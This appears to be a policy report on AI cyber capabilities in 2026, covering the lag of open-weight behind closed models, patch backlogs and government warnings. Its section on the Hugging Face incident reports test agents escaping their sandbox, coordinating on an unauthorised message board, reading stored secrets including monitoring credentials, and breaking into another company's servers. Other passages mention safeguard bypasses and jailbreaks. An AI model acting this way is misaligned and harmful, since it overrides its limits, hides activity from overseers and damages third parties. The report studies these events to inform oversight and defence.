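One of the ranges, Doing Life, is a small company network that follows basic security guidance, with antivirus software on every machine and weaker login methods switched off. Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). These are too few attempts to show which model is better. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) puts the cost at about $42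 per successful run.

Moonshot had tried to make the model less dangerous by cutting hacking data before publishing the weights, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Even if this reduced the model's hacking ability, the model still matched Mythos 5 on these ranges.

An open-weight model had therefore very probably matched Mythos Preview by December 2026. GLM-5.3 came close at exploits, and Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, a slightly stronger model, at whole attacks. Lambert thinks GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold "by all measures", but AISI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first to reach Mythos 5's level on ranges, which suggests that GLM-5.3 was still behind on long attacks.

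AISI concluded that the lag had "broadly held" since July. But if the best models are improving faster, the difference in skill can grow even while the lag in months stays constant. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 failed to finish Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, which GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten.

The lag may also make restrictions look more effective against criminals than they are. AISI switched off Mythos 5's safeguards for the comparison, while Kimi K3.1 Pro ran as Moonshot released it and refused nothing. A criminal without approved access can use closed models only with their safeguards on. For that person, an open-weight model can be the best available tool months before it matches the frontier.

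### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the period before a capability spreads an "adaptation buffer", when people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. She was answering Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who had proposed keeping dangerous AI from malicious users by tracking advanced chips, protecting model weights and building safeguards.

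Toner distinguishes between controlling the frontier and controlling a fixed capability. A government that wants to track the most advanced models can concentrate on the few companies with enough chips to train them. But the ability to hack a power grid is a fixed capability, which keeps getting cheaper to reproduce once someone has achieved it. Officials would have to watch more and more people with smaller and smaller computers, so the controls would become more intrusive and less effective.

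Z.ai's models give some support to her view of costs. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, according to Sivesind, and its successor has 320 billion, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The newer model writes exploits much better with less than half the parameters, but it is still far too large for an ordinary laptop.

Toner still supports keeping new models private for a while, because that postpones the end of the buffer. Better forecasts can also lengthen the buffer by starting it earlier, since defenders can begin preparing once they know a capability is coming. By that reasoning, a government that tests a model early gives defenders more time only if it tells them what it found.

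She also accepts that the buffer may be too short. AI could advance so fast that several dangers arrive at once, or new techniques could suddenly make already-downloaded models much better at hacking.

### How the April window turned out

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. If AISI's estimated lag of four to seven months holds, an open-weight model would match it roughly between 7 August and 7 November.

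| Open-weight model | Date | Months after 7 April | Closest approach to Mythos | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Mid-June | A little over 2 | Similar at finding flaws in targeted tests | Sivesind |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July, with weights due by 27 July | A little over 3 | Finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts, but completed no full exploits | UK AISI and CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Late August for the weights | Nearly 5 | Close to Mythos Preview at building exploits | Abdullahi |
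| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November for the weights | About 7 to 8 | Comparable to Mythos 5 on three ranges | AISI |

The forecast was good, given that its data came from before the April jump. Exploit writing arrived early in the forecast window, and long attacks arrived around the end of it. A model may have matched Mythos Preview on long attacks before Kimi K3.1 Pro did, because AISI compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with a stronger model. Moonshot published a match for Mythos 5 about five to six months after that model's release on 9 June.

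A government review uses up part of such a window if it keeps defenders waiting while rivals continue their work. The 30 days that the June executive order allows would take up about a quarter of a four-month window, or a seventh of a seven-month one.

| Delay before defenders get the model | Share of a 4-month window | Share of a 7-month window |
|---|---|---|
| 13 days, the length of GPT-5.6's limited preview | 11% | 6% |
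| 30 days, the most the order allows | 25% | 14% |
| 90 days, as in the draft order | 74% | 42% |

For GPT-5.6, the delay applied only to defenders outside the small group of preview partners. Even in a full 30-day review, some of the time is useful because the government can use the model to check its own networks. But the table shows that Trump's decision to cut the review from 90 days to 30 mattered, because with a four-month lag, the longer review would have left trusted partners only about a month of access before an open-weight model caught up.

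The calculation assumes that rivals' progress doesn't depend on when a model is released. If they rely on distillation, which means training their own models on the released model's answers, a delayed release holds them back too, and defenders lose less from the delay. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suspected that Z.ai had distilled GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai didn't respond to Axios' request for comment.

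The Decoder, a technology news site, suggested that distillation may also explain why Kimi K3 was so far behind on exploits. This is plausible, because a developer can't learn much about exploits from a model that refuses to write them. If The Decoder is right, safeguards on served models slow rival developers as well as criminals. But GLM-5.3's progress a month later suggests that any delay was short, or that Z.ai found another way to train those skills.

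### When restrictions fail

A restriction can fail long before anyone builds an equally capable model. By June, unauthorised people had reportedly used restricted models, according to Ferren's Council on Foreign Relations article. The export order had also followed a reported bypass of Fable 5's safeguards. These failures don't necessarily spread the capability widely, because a few unauthorised users may keep their access to themselves and a bypass may unlock only part of what a model can do.

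Bypasses are common. The non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. When a developer finds a bypass in a model it serves, it can block the bypass for every user at once, as Anthropic did with the technique in Amazon's report. But theft of a closed model's weights would be as hard to reverse as publishing them, because the thief could run the model without the developer's controls.

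Attackers can also misuse a model for some time before the developer hosting it notices. In autumn 2025 Anthropic disclosed that attackers had used its Claude model in a large espionage campaign. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes the campaign as the first of its kind conducted almost entirely by AI. The attackers didn't need Mythos, which Anthropic announced months later, so restricting access to it would not have stopped them. Anthropic could at least detect the campaign because it ran the model.

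Booz Allen also cites reports that suspected Chinese attackers used autonomous AI against several government organisations in an Asian country in August 2026. If they ran an open-weight model on their own machines, no developer could have seen their requests or closed their account.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, although no outsider had misused the models. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, the benchmark in which a model must exploit known flaws. The agents, copies of the models working on separate tasks, escaped the isolated test environment, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face while looking for answers to the test.

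Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had never intended to release, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use with safeguards, also took part.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained complete control of at least one. They also downloaded four private code repositories and obtained some internal data. Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring. OpenAI said the incident didn't affect its customers' data, but OpenAI (2026) also found that its models had used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on other companies' services during the incident.

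Part of the trouble was that the agents kept trying when a task seemed impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those unsolved tasks accounted for 93 percent of those the agents discussed on a message board they had set up without authorisation. Many agents already had an answer that OpenAI's grading would have accepted, but they kept working because they expected a stricter check.

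OpenAI missed several chances to stop them. In late May, an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. The people who handled a related outage in early July didn't know how significant this behavior was, so they repaired the system and let the tests resume. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company traced the attack to its own models the next day. Fortune (2026) reported that the same research model had also escaped from test environments on other occasions.

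OpenAI had turned off the usual refusals to find out how much the models could do. That is reasonable in a capability test, but the test didn't require turning off the monitoring too. OpenAI later concluded that its current system for monitoring the models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. It also found that its models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when it tested them with the setup and instructions it uses for ChatGPT customers.

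A developer's internal use of a model therefore also counts as access. Tiers and identity checks control which customers may use a model, but they don't apply when the developer itself connects a model to tools and runs it with fewer safeguards. The government's voluntary review wouldn't necessarily help either, because it gives officials access before a developer releases a model to others, and OpenAI had no plans to release this one.

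The incident showed that a restricted capability could cause damage outside the company before any customer could use it. It didn't give criminals the research model, so it didn't shorten the open-weight lag. OpenAI has since quarantined the model's weights. It now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol is trained or tested with tools. After a severe alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

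### What would settle the question

GPT-6 Astra is a clearer test of the lag than Mythos Preview was. OpenAI released it in September, and it was the earlier of the two Astra models that beat Zero Energy. If the lag is still four to seven months, an open-weight model should match it between January and April 2027. A match before January would mean that the lag is shrinking and that long reviews are becoming more harmful to defenders. If no open-weight model has come close by summer 2027, restrictions are keeping the capability scarce for longer than AISI's estimate suggests.

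AISI and CAISI would need to run the open and closed models on the same exploit tests and cyber ranges, with the same budget and supporting software. They should also let skilled testers retrain the open models and run them many times, because attackers can do both. Separate dates for finding flaws, writing exploits and completing whole attacks would be more useful than one overall lag. For Mythos Preview, those dates ranged from June to November.

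To show how often restrictions fail, developers would have to report how many unauthorised users they find, how long each had access and what they did with it, along with any escapes during internal tests. Better tests won't provide this information. Investigators could also record which model an attacker used whenever they can identify it. Tighter rules for served models will do little to prevent serious attacks if most of them involve open-weight models. If more of them involve stolen accounts and bypassed safeguards, developers could keep the capability scarce for longer by improving their own controls.

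## What defenders do with the time gained

Restricting a model makes people safer only if defenders use the time gained to fix flaws that attackers would otherwise find later. AISI estimates that open-weight models lag four to seven months behind closed ones, so defenders have about that long. If a restricted model finds a flaw in April and nobody has fixed it by November, an attacker with a downloaded model may be able to find it too.

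### From discovery to an installed patch

One flaw Mythos Preview found was in wolfSSL, an open-source library that handles encryption on billions of devices. Anthropic said in its May update on Project Glasswing that the model had built an exploit that would let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website's identity. The attacker could then have run a fake bank website that looked genuine. wolfSSL now has a patch.

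A flaw like this goes through five steps before the people who use the software are safe:

1. The model finds the flaw. This is now the quick part. By 22 May, Mythos Preview had flagged 6,202 flaws in open-source projects that it considered high- or critical-severity, the top two ratings.
2. Someone confirms it. Anthropic or one of six outside security firms reproduces the flaw, reassesses its severity and checks whether a fix already exists. They had done this for only 1,752 of the 6,202.
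3. Anthropic reports it privately to the maintainers. In May, 827 confirmed serious flaws were still waiting for this step.
4. The maintainers write a patch. Serious flaws took two weeks on average, but that figure presumably leaves out the many flaws that still had no patch.
5. Users install the patch. With a library like wolfSSL, device makers first have to build the new version into their own updates.

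A fix can also get stuck between the last two steps. In *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, Bressers (2026) discusses fixes that developers have added to a project's main code but not to a version they have released. Attackers can study such a fix while users have nothing to install. Many devices stay unpatched even after a release. Anthropic wrote in June that a large fraction of real-world harm comes from flaws that are public but patched on only some devices.

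These delays can easily use up the time gained. If a flaw waits two months for confirmation and the maintainers then take 90 days to fix it, the usual limit before a finder publishes the details, the patch arrives about five months after the discovery, and users still have to install it.

### What the early users found

The companies with early access to Mythos Preview mostly looked for flaws in their own software, so they could skip some of these steps. Anthropic said its first 50 or so partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in a month. Several partners told Anthropic they were finding bugs over ten times faster than before.

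Mozilla gave the clearest account of flaws being both found and fixed. It fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high- or critical-severity, and considered the model's false alarm rate better than that of human testers.

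Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks also reported that Mythos Preview combined several minor bugs into a serious exploit, according to Epoch AI. Knowing which bugs can be combined helps a security team decide which to fix first. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, gave less detail. It said the model was better than earlier ones and had found "additional opportunities" to strengthen some of its best-tested code.

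These accounts come from the partners themselves, who all had reason to be pleased with a model they were among the first to get. Public records give an independent check. Epoch AI counted the high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities that 21 notable organisations, including Microsoft, Apple, Oracle and the Linux project, recorded in the CVE system, a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. The count was 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May.

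Higher spending may explain some of that rise, since Anthropic's credits and similar funding from OpenAI paid for extra searches. Mozilla's comparison is better evidence of skill, because many of the flaws in version 150 were probably already in version 148, where Opus 4.6 missed them. But Anthropic didn't say how much Mozilla spent on each search.

Defenders also did well with a model that any business could buy. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, Anthropic's code scanner, customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic thinks this went faster than its open-source work largely because businesses were fixing their own code and didn't have to wait for volunteers. Having staff who can change the code may therefore matter more than having the newest model.

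### Whether maintainers can keep up

Anthropic keeps a public count of the flaws it reports to open-source projects. Coopersmith (2026) shared the first figures with a security mailing list in May, in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) updated them in November.

| Date in 2026 | Flaws reported to maintainers | Known to be patched | Share patched | Source |
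|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 1,596 | 97 | 6% | Coopersmith |
| 2 November | 5,087 | 629 | 12% | Anthropic |

The share of patched flaws doubled, but the number without a known patch roughly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Maintainers patched about three flaws a day over those months. At that pace they would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws.

In June the security expert Bruce Schneier found the numbers odd. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he complained that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Anthropic had already addressed the lack of patches, saying that it expected many more before its 90-day window closed and thought it was missing some that maintainers had released without an announcement.

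The 90 days have passed for the flaws Anthropic had reported by 22 May. In early September, Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patches in total, according to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). Even if all of them fixed flaws reported by 22 May, only about a quarter of those flaws had a known patch more than three months later.

Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, is even more critical but overstates the problem. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) says Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings between September and November and recorded just 15 more fixes. By the dashboard's figures, maintainers patched about 208 flaws in those two months. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that VulnCheck counted the 217 flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, a separate and less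 complete list, whereas the dashboard counts 629 for which maintainers have published a fix.

The backlog also contains many reports that don't describe a serious danger. Garrity found that, among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical and the maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way. According to VulnCheck, the curl project's maintainers had rejected 19 of the 34 reports it had published from Anthropic's open-source scanner, confirmed six as low-severity and still had nine to assess.

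Anthropic has a much better record among findings that experts have checked. Outside firms judged 94.2 percent of 6,376 findings to be valid. But those are only 17 percent of what its models had found by November, and "valid" includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix.

Volunteers now do more of the work of checking reported flaws. Since 8 October, open-source projects have been able to sign up for Anthropic's scanner, and nearly 5,000 of its reports have gone to maintainers unchecked, at the projects' request. On 26 October, curl stopped accepting private reports of low- and medium-severity flaws because of what it called an "avalanche" of reports from all sources. People must now report these flaws publicly, where attackers can read about them before there is a fix.

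Cornelißen runs a much smaller AI scanning service that checks every flaw before reporting it and includes proof. Projects have fixed 80 percent of its 120 findings. He is comparing Anthropic with his own product, and 120 findings are far easier to handle than 5,000. But his results fit Anthropic's view that human checking is the limiting factor.

### How soon attackers strike

The security company Mandiant said in March that patches came out an average of seven days after exploits, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026). This average presumably covers only the small minority of flaws that attackers used. For those flaws, installing the patch on the day of its release would often have been too late.

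Keeping a flaw secret until the fix is ready is also getting less reliable, because AI can build exploits from public clues, as GLM-5.3 did from Firefox's published fixes. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that projects therefore need to write and release fixes faster.

So far, attackers have made little visible use of the flaws Anthropic found. By November, VulnCheck had tracked 442 CVE entries credited to Anthropic and knew of attacks using two of them. VulnCheck reads this as a sign that the danger was overstated, but the number of attacks could also be low because defenders patched the important flaws in time. The 442 entries also leave out most of the flaws Anthropic has reported.

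The evidence is stronger that others are finding the same flaws. Findings marked as duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November. Some may be repeats among Anthropic's own findings, but VulnCheck thinks other people are reporting the flaws first while Anthropic's reports wait. If honest researchers can find these flaws, attackers probably can too.

### What the US government has done

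Section 2 of the 2 June executive order dealt with repairing American systems. The White House gave CISA 30 days to issue binding directives for civilian agencies and to help others get security tools. It also gave the Treasury 30 days to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws. Other provisions covered military systems and hiring security specialists.

CISA acted quickly, issuing a directive on 10 June, BOD 26-04, that sorts flaws by urgency. If a flaw meets all four of the directive's criteria, agencies have three days to fix it and must also check whether anyone has already broken in, CyberScoop reported. That check makes sense if exploits often come before patches. Agencies got 180 days, until 7 December, to start meeting the deadlines, so in early December it was too soon to judge whether they could.

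CISA was already setting short deadlines for individual flaws. In August it gave agencies until the 27th to fix an Oracle flaw that attackers were using to read or change data without logging in (Waqas, 2026, *CISA Warns Agencies to Patch Actively Exploited Oracle WebLogic Proxy Flaw*). CISA's directives apply only to federal agencies, so these deadlines don't bind hospitals, banks or water companies.

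The clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, started in mid-July, about two weeks after its deadline. The White House (2026) said at the time that Gold Eagle was already taking in reports of vulnerabilities and deciding which were most urgent. The announcement gave no figures, and the government doesn't appear to have published any results since.

Reports reach Gold Eagle through VINCE, an existing system at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Software there analyses and ranks the reports, and analysts then decide which flaws to take up with the developers. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that the institute's coordination centre couldn't afford enough analysts. She also warned that a single database of unpatched flaws would be a "juicy target" for attackers.

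Her warning about a central target seems reasonable for any system the government runs. Bracken (2026), in *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate*, reported that on 1 December members of Congress questioned bank regulators about their defences after a breach of a Treasury system. There is no public indication that the breach involved Gold Eagle.

Other experts doubted that the country needed another clearinghouse. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding firm Corridor, pointed out that Congress had given CISA this job before the administration cut the agency's staff and partnerships. IBM and Red Hat, the Linux Foundation and the security firm Chainguard had started their own coordination projects. According to GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, Gold Eagle's success depends on whether companies trust it enough to share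 their findings.

Gold Eagle could still be useful at the end of the process. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, thought companies had become good at confirming flaws without the government's help. He thought the government could play a more important role by telling people about flaws and what to do about them. Officials could use their intelligence on hostile states to tell a power company which of fifty patches to install first.

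### Who was left out

The executive order directed CISA to "facilitate access" to security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate, for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. It set no target for how many should get access and provided no new money, but it told the White House budget office to look for existing grants that could support people developing AI tools to detect vulnerabilities. Those grants would speed up finding vulnerabilities, which is already the fastest step, but a rural hospital mostly needs someone to install patches.

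TechInformed pointed out a risk in OpenAI's plan to reach small operators through managed security providers, which look after many customers' systems. The plan moves much of the responsibility for oversight to those providers. An attacker who breaks into one of them may also get into all its customers' networks.

Volunteer maintainers have received more in model credits than in money. Anthropic gave $4 million directly to open-source security organisations and in August added a fund with $35 million in Claude credits, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. Credits help maintainers check reports and draft patches, but they don't pay maintainers for the time they spend on review.

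OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme deals with the shortage of time more directly. Security researchers confirm the flaws, remove duplicates and write patches before the maintainers see the reports. SecurityWeek reported that more than 30 projects, including curl and Python, had joined by the programme's launch in June. Anthropic has sent reports to 680 projects, so a programme the size of OpenAI's can reach only a small part of the backlog.

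Organisations outside the United States got access later, and their access was less assured. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Glasswing, including power, water and healthcare providers, according to Plushcap's *Expanding Project Glasswing*. Ten days into that month's export order, Axios reported that OpenAI had partnerships with seven countries and EU institutions. None of the seven countries is in Africa or Latin America, although people there use much of the same software.

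OpenAI's October blueprint calls for more advanced AI for defenders. OpenAI also hosts a separate appeal that covers small operators. The appeal calls on governments to give hospitals, water utilities and local authorities defensive AI, authorised testing and hands-on support from trusted security firms, and on AI companies to provide "significant funding" and training.

In *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026), OpenSSF responded to recent flaws in PHP, a programming language for websites, by asking policymakers for sustained investment in open-source software. A single round of credits can pay for a search for flaws, but maintainers will have to deal with new reports every time a better model comes out.

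### How to tell whether the window was used

Moussouris wanted the government to record a baseline for Gold Eagle at the start, because otherwise "nobody will ever know if this helped". Restricted access in general needs a baseline for the same reason. Counts of flaws found are a poor measure of safety, and even Anthropic's count of patches stops too early, since *About this dashboard* defines a flaw as patched once a fix has landed in the project, whether or not anyone has installed it.

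Open-weight models now allow a more direct test. Researchers could run Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5 on AISI's ranges, on the versions of important programs in use in April. They would list the serious flaws it found, since an attacker with the model could have found and used the same ones. They would then check how many of those flaws had a patch by the time Moonshot published the model's weights in November, and how many machines had installed each patch.

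The researchers would also need a comparison group of similar programs whose maintainers had no early access to Mythos. If both groups fixed about the same share of their flaws, early access made little difference. If the Glasswing partners fixed a much larger share, the researchers would still have to account for the partners' larger budgets.

Installation is the hardest part to measure. Researchers can often see which version of a program a public web server runs, but not what the machines inside a hospital run. CISA could publish how often agencies meet the three-day deadline, and security vendors could report how long their customers take to install urgent patches. They should give separate figures for small operators, because a few large cloud companies that patch within hours could make the average look good while rural hospitals stay exposed for months.

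## How government warnings set risk assumptions

CISA's three-day deadline for the most urgent patches is based on how soon it believes attackers will use a newly published flaw. Few organisations can measure that themselves, so they rely on what agencies and security companies tell them. When the agencies change their view, thousands of organisations may need new deadlines, more staff and more money.

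### From an assumption to a budget

Suppose a hospital expects attackers to need about three weeks to exploit a new flaw, so it allows two weeks to install urgent patches. One urgent patch arrives every two weeks. Testing it and installing it on every machine takes 60 hours, which one employee can do in normal working hours. That employee costs £60,000 a year, including overheads.

The managers then read the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025. The agency wrote that the time between disclosure and exploitation "has shrunk to days" and that AI would almost certainly reduce it further. The managers cut the deadline to three days. The work still takes 60 hours, but staff must now do 20 hours of it a day, so three people must be on duty every day, including weekends, for a total of 8,760 hours a year. A full-time employee works about 1,700 hours a year,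 so the hospital needs about five people and £300,000. It pays five times as much as before for the same amount of patching, mostly to have people available.

The hospital could save some of this by putting staff on call, or by letting software install patches automatically and accepting less testing. If the hospital keeps the old deadline and attackers really need only five days, each urgent flaw could leave it exposed for nine days.

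The advice has since become stricter. After two models beat AISI's hardest range, the NCSC wanted IT teams to patch in hours and told them to expose less to the internet, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. Reducing exposure may be easier for the hospital than patching in hours, because a machine that outsiders can't reach can usually wait longer for its patch.

Public bodies often struggle to fund cyber resilience. A 2025 government review found that funding decisions typically favoured programmes with short-term, predictable returns, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office. Preventing a break-in is hard to present as a return. In November the NCSC's *Cyber chief* announcement called for urgent investment in resilience. *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026) quoted the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne: "For decades we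 have collectively got away with tech on the cheap." But the NCSC doesn't set other organisations' budgets, so it can only urge them to spend more.

### How a warning reaches regulators, boards and insurers

Britain's response to Mythos Preview shows how quickly a test result can reach company boards. By 16 April, nine days after Anthropic announced the model, the government had sent business leaders an open letter citing AISI's analysis of it, according to Wired-Gov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026). Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, urged boards to discuss cyber risk regularly and not leave it to their IT teams. Computer Weekly reported that she also recommended rehearsing the response to an attack, considering cyber insurance, and using help from their sectors' regulators.

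None of this advice was compulsory, but lawyers give it more force when they pass it on to their clients. After the Five Eyes agencies issued their statement in June, Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at Covington, stressed that the agencies regard cyber risk as a responsibility of company leaders. A director who has received that advice will find it harder to argue after a breach that nobody could have foreseen it.

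Regulators can turn a warning into a rule, as CISA did with its directive setting a three-day deadline for federal agencies. But CISA issued the directive twelve days before the Five Eyes statement, so the statement can't have caused it.

Insurers can affect many companies at once by changing what they ask of customers. They commonly ask applicants how fast they install patches and whether remote logins require a second proof of identity. But insurers base their prices largely on past claims, and the agencies warned that the past had become a poor guide. If an insurer waits for claims to rise, it will change its terms only after the attacks have happened.

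### The Five Eyes statement of 22 June

Six officials signed the statement, whose full title is *The AI shift in cyber risk: why leaders must act now*. They were Stephanie Crowe of Australia, Rajiv Gupta of Canada, Catriona Robinson of New Zealand, Richard Horne of Britain, and two Americans, David Imbordino of the NSA and Nick Andersen of CISA. In the version published by the NSA, they wrote that "cyber risk assumptions can become outdated in months, not years". They urged leaders to do five things:

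1. Reduce the number of systems that outsiders can reach.
2. Install patches faster.
3. Deal with old systems that no longer get security updates.
4. Limit who can access critical systems, and require strong logins.
5. Rehearse for incidents, on the assumption that some attacks will succeed.

The signatories acknowledged that these actions "are not new". They also wanted defenders to use AI themselves to find flaws earlier and notice unusual behaviour.

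The six signatories didn't name a model or say how capable one would have to be before organisations should worry. They gave no number of days for patching, so a company that already patches within a week can't tell whether that is fast enough. They took no position on who should get the strongest models, although the US export order was in force that day. Four of the signatories came from countries whose citizens the US was barring from Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

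Some press reports made the warning sound stronger than it was. CBS News' *AI on pace to bypass cybersecurity systems in months, not years* used a story from the news agency AFP, but the officials had made the smaller claim that assumptions could go out of date. A company can misjudge how soon attackers will strike and still keep them out. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* treated the attacks as a future event, although the officials had written that adversaries "are already using AI".

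The officials were partly to blame for the confusion. They predicted that frontier models would exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence, and added, "The timeline is not years, it is months," but never explained what they expected to happen in that time.

### How the NCSC's forecasts turned out

The NCSC has published forecasts specific enough to check. *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, from January 2024, looked two years ahead, and the May 2025 assessment covered the period to 2027. Tech Monitor reported that Pat McFadden, then a senior minister, introduced the later assessment as a declassified intelligence assessment.

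Both use the fixed probability scale that British intelligence analysts share. "Almost certain" means at least 95 percent, "highly likely" 80 to 90 percent, "unlikely" 25 to 35 percent and "a remote chance" 5 percent or less. An event that analysts call unlikely should happen about three times in ten.

| Forecast | What followed | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **January 2024** | | |
| AI will almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks within two years | The NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks in late November 2026 | Right direction, perhaps too early |
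| AI will help attackers most with phishing and similar deception | Developers' threat reports found attackers mostly using AI to improve existing methods such as phishing | Held |
| More advanced uses are unlikely before 2025 | No model completed one of AISI's expert tasks until April 2025 | Held |
| AI will give attackers little or no help in moving through a hacked network | Attackers ran an espionage campaign almost entirely with Claude in autumn 2025 | Expected the change too late |
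| **May 2025** | | |
| AI will almost certainly shorten the time from disclosure to exploitation | Mandiant found that patches came out an average of seven days after exploits | Held |
| Fully automated advanced attacks are unlikely to 2027 | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 with nobody directing them | Expected the change too late |
| Only highly capable states will get the full benefit in the near term | An open-weight model matched Mythos 5 on AISI's ranges | Doubtful |
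| AI will mostly improve existing methods of attack to 2027 | The NCSC found no AI-assisted attack that exploited a new kind of weakness | Holding |
| There is only a remote chance that all defenders will have AI tools by 2027 | Access still depended on vetting and money | Holding |

The forecast about fully automated attacks matters most for the dispute over access. The NCSC thought that such attacks were unlikely before 2027 and that skilled people would have to stay involved. Eleven months later, Mythos Preview completed a whole simulated attack by itself, and the break-in at Hugging Face followed in July. No hostile group was using OpenAI's models, so the break-in is better evidence of what models can do than of what criminals were doing. Still, a defender who took the forecast as a reason to ignore the risk until 2027 would have been badly unprepared.

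The first row is harder to judge. The NCSC may have had classified evidence of an earlier rise, and a count of attacks doesn't show how many AI made possible. But the clearest public sign of a rise came ten months after the two-year period ended.

The NCSC predicted attackers' habits more accurately than models' skills. Attackers change slowly because the old methods still work. The agency's annual review recorded 1,831 reported attacks in the year to August 2026, of which 337 needed its help and 80 were nationally significant. The IT Nerd (2026) reports in *UK warns AI-powered ransomware will likely target critical infrastructure by 2028* that most successful break-ins still relied on unpatched flaws, stolen passwords or deception. An organisation that followed the NCSC's ordinary advice would have prepared for most of the right threats, even where the agency's forecasts about models were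 wrong.

The NCSC also said what could make its forecasts fail. Its January 2024 assessment assumed no major breakthrough in AI, an assumption the agency said "should be kept under review". By May 2025 it expected the most important development to be AI that helps people find and exploit flaws, and it warned that "technical surprise is likely". It was right about both. Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead”* reports that Google has since disrupted the first campaign to use a zero-day exploit developed by AI.

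The newest forecasts run to 2028, the period that the NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* covers. In June, Horne said attackers would likely be using AI by then to exploit known flaws in old technology on a large scale, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. In November the agency went further, judging it highly likely that by 2028 someone would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure, locking an organisation's files and demanding payment. This forecast has a date and a target, so people will be able to check it if the NCSC explains what counts as "AI-powered".

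### The cryptography warnings of December

Much internet encryption depends on mathematical problems that are too hard for ordinary computers to solve. A large quantum computer could solve some of them, so governments had begun moving to "post-quantum" standards based on different problems. Two sets of AI discoveries then became public within three days of each other, and many people confused them.

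Anthropic published the first on 30 November. It concerned lattices, the mathematics behind two of the new standards. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the company had found no practical way to break them but was "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run.

On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director's office announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies added that the discoveries did "not present an immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA separately told the operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new standards.

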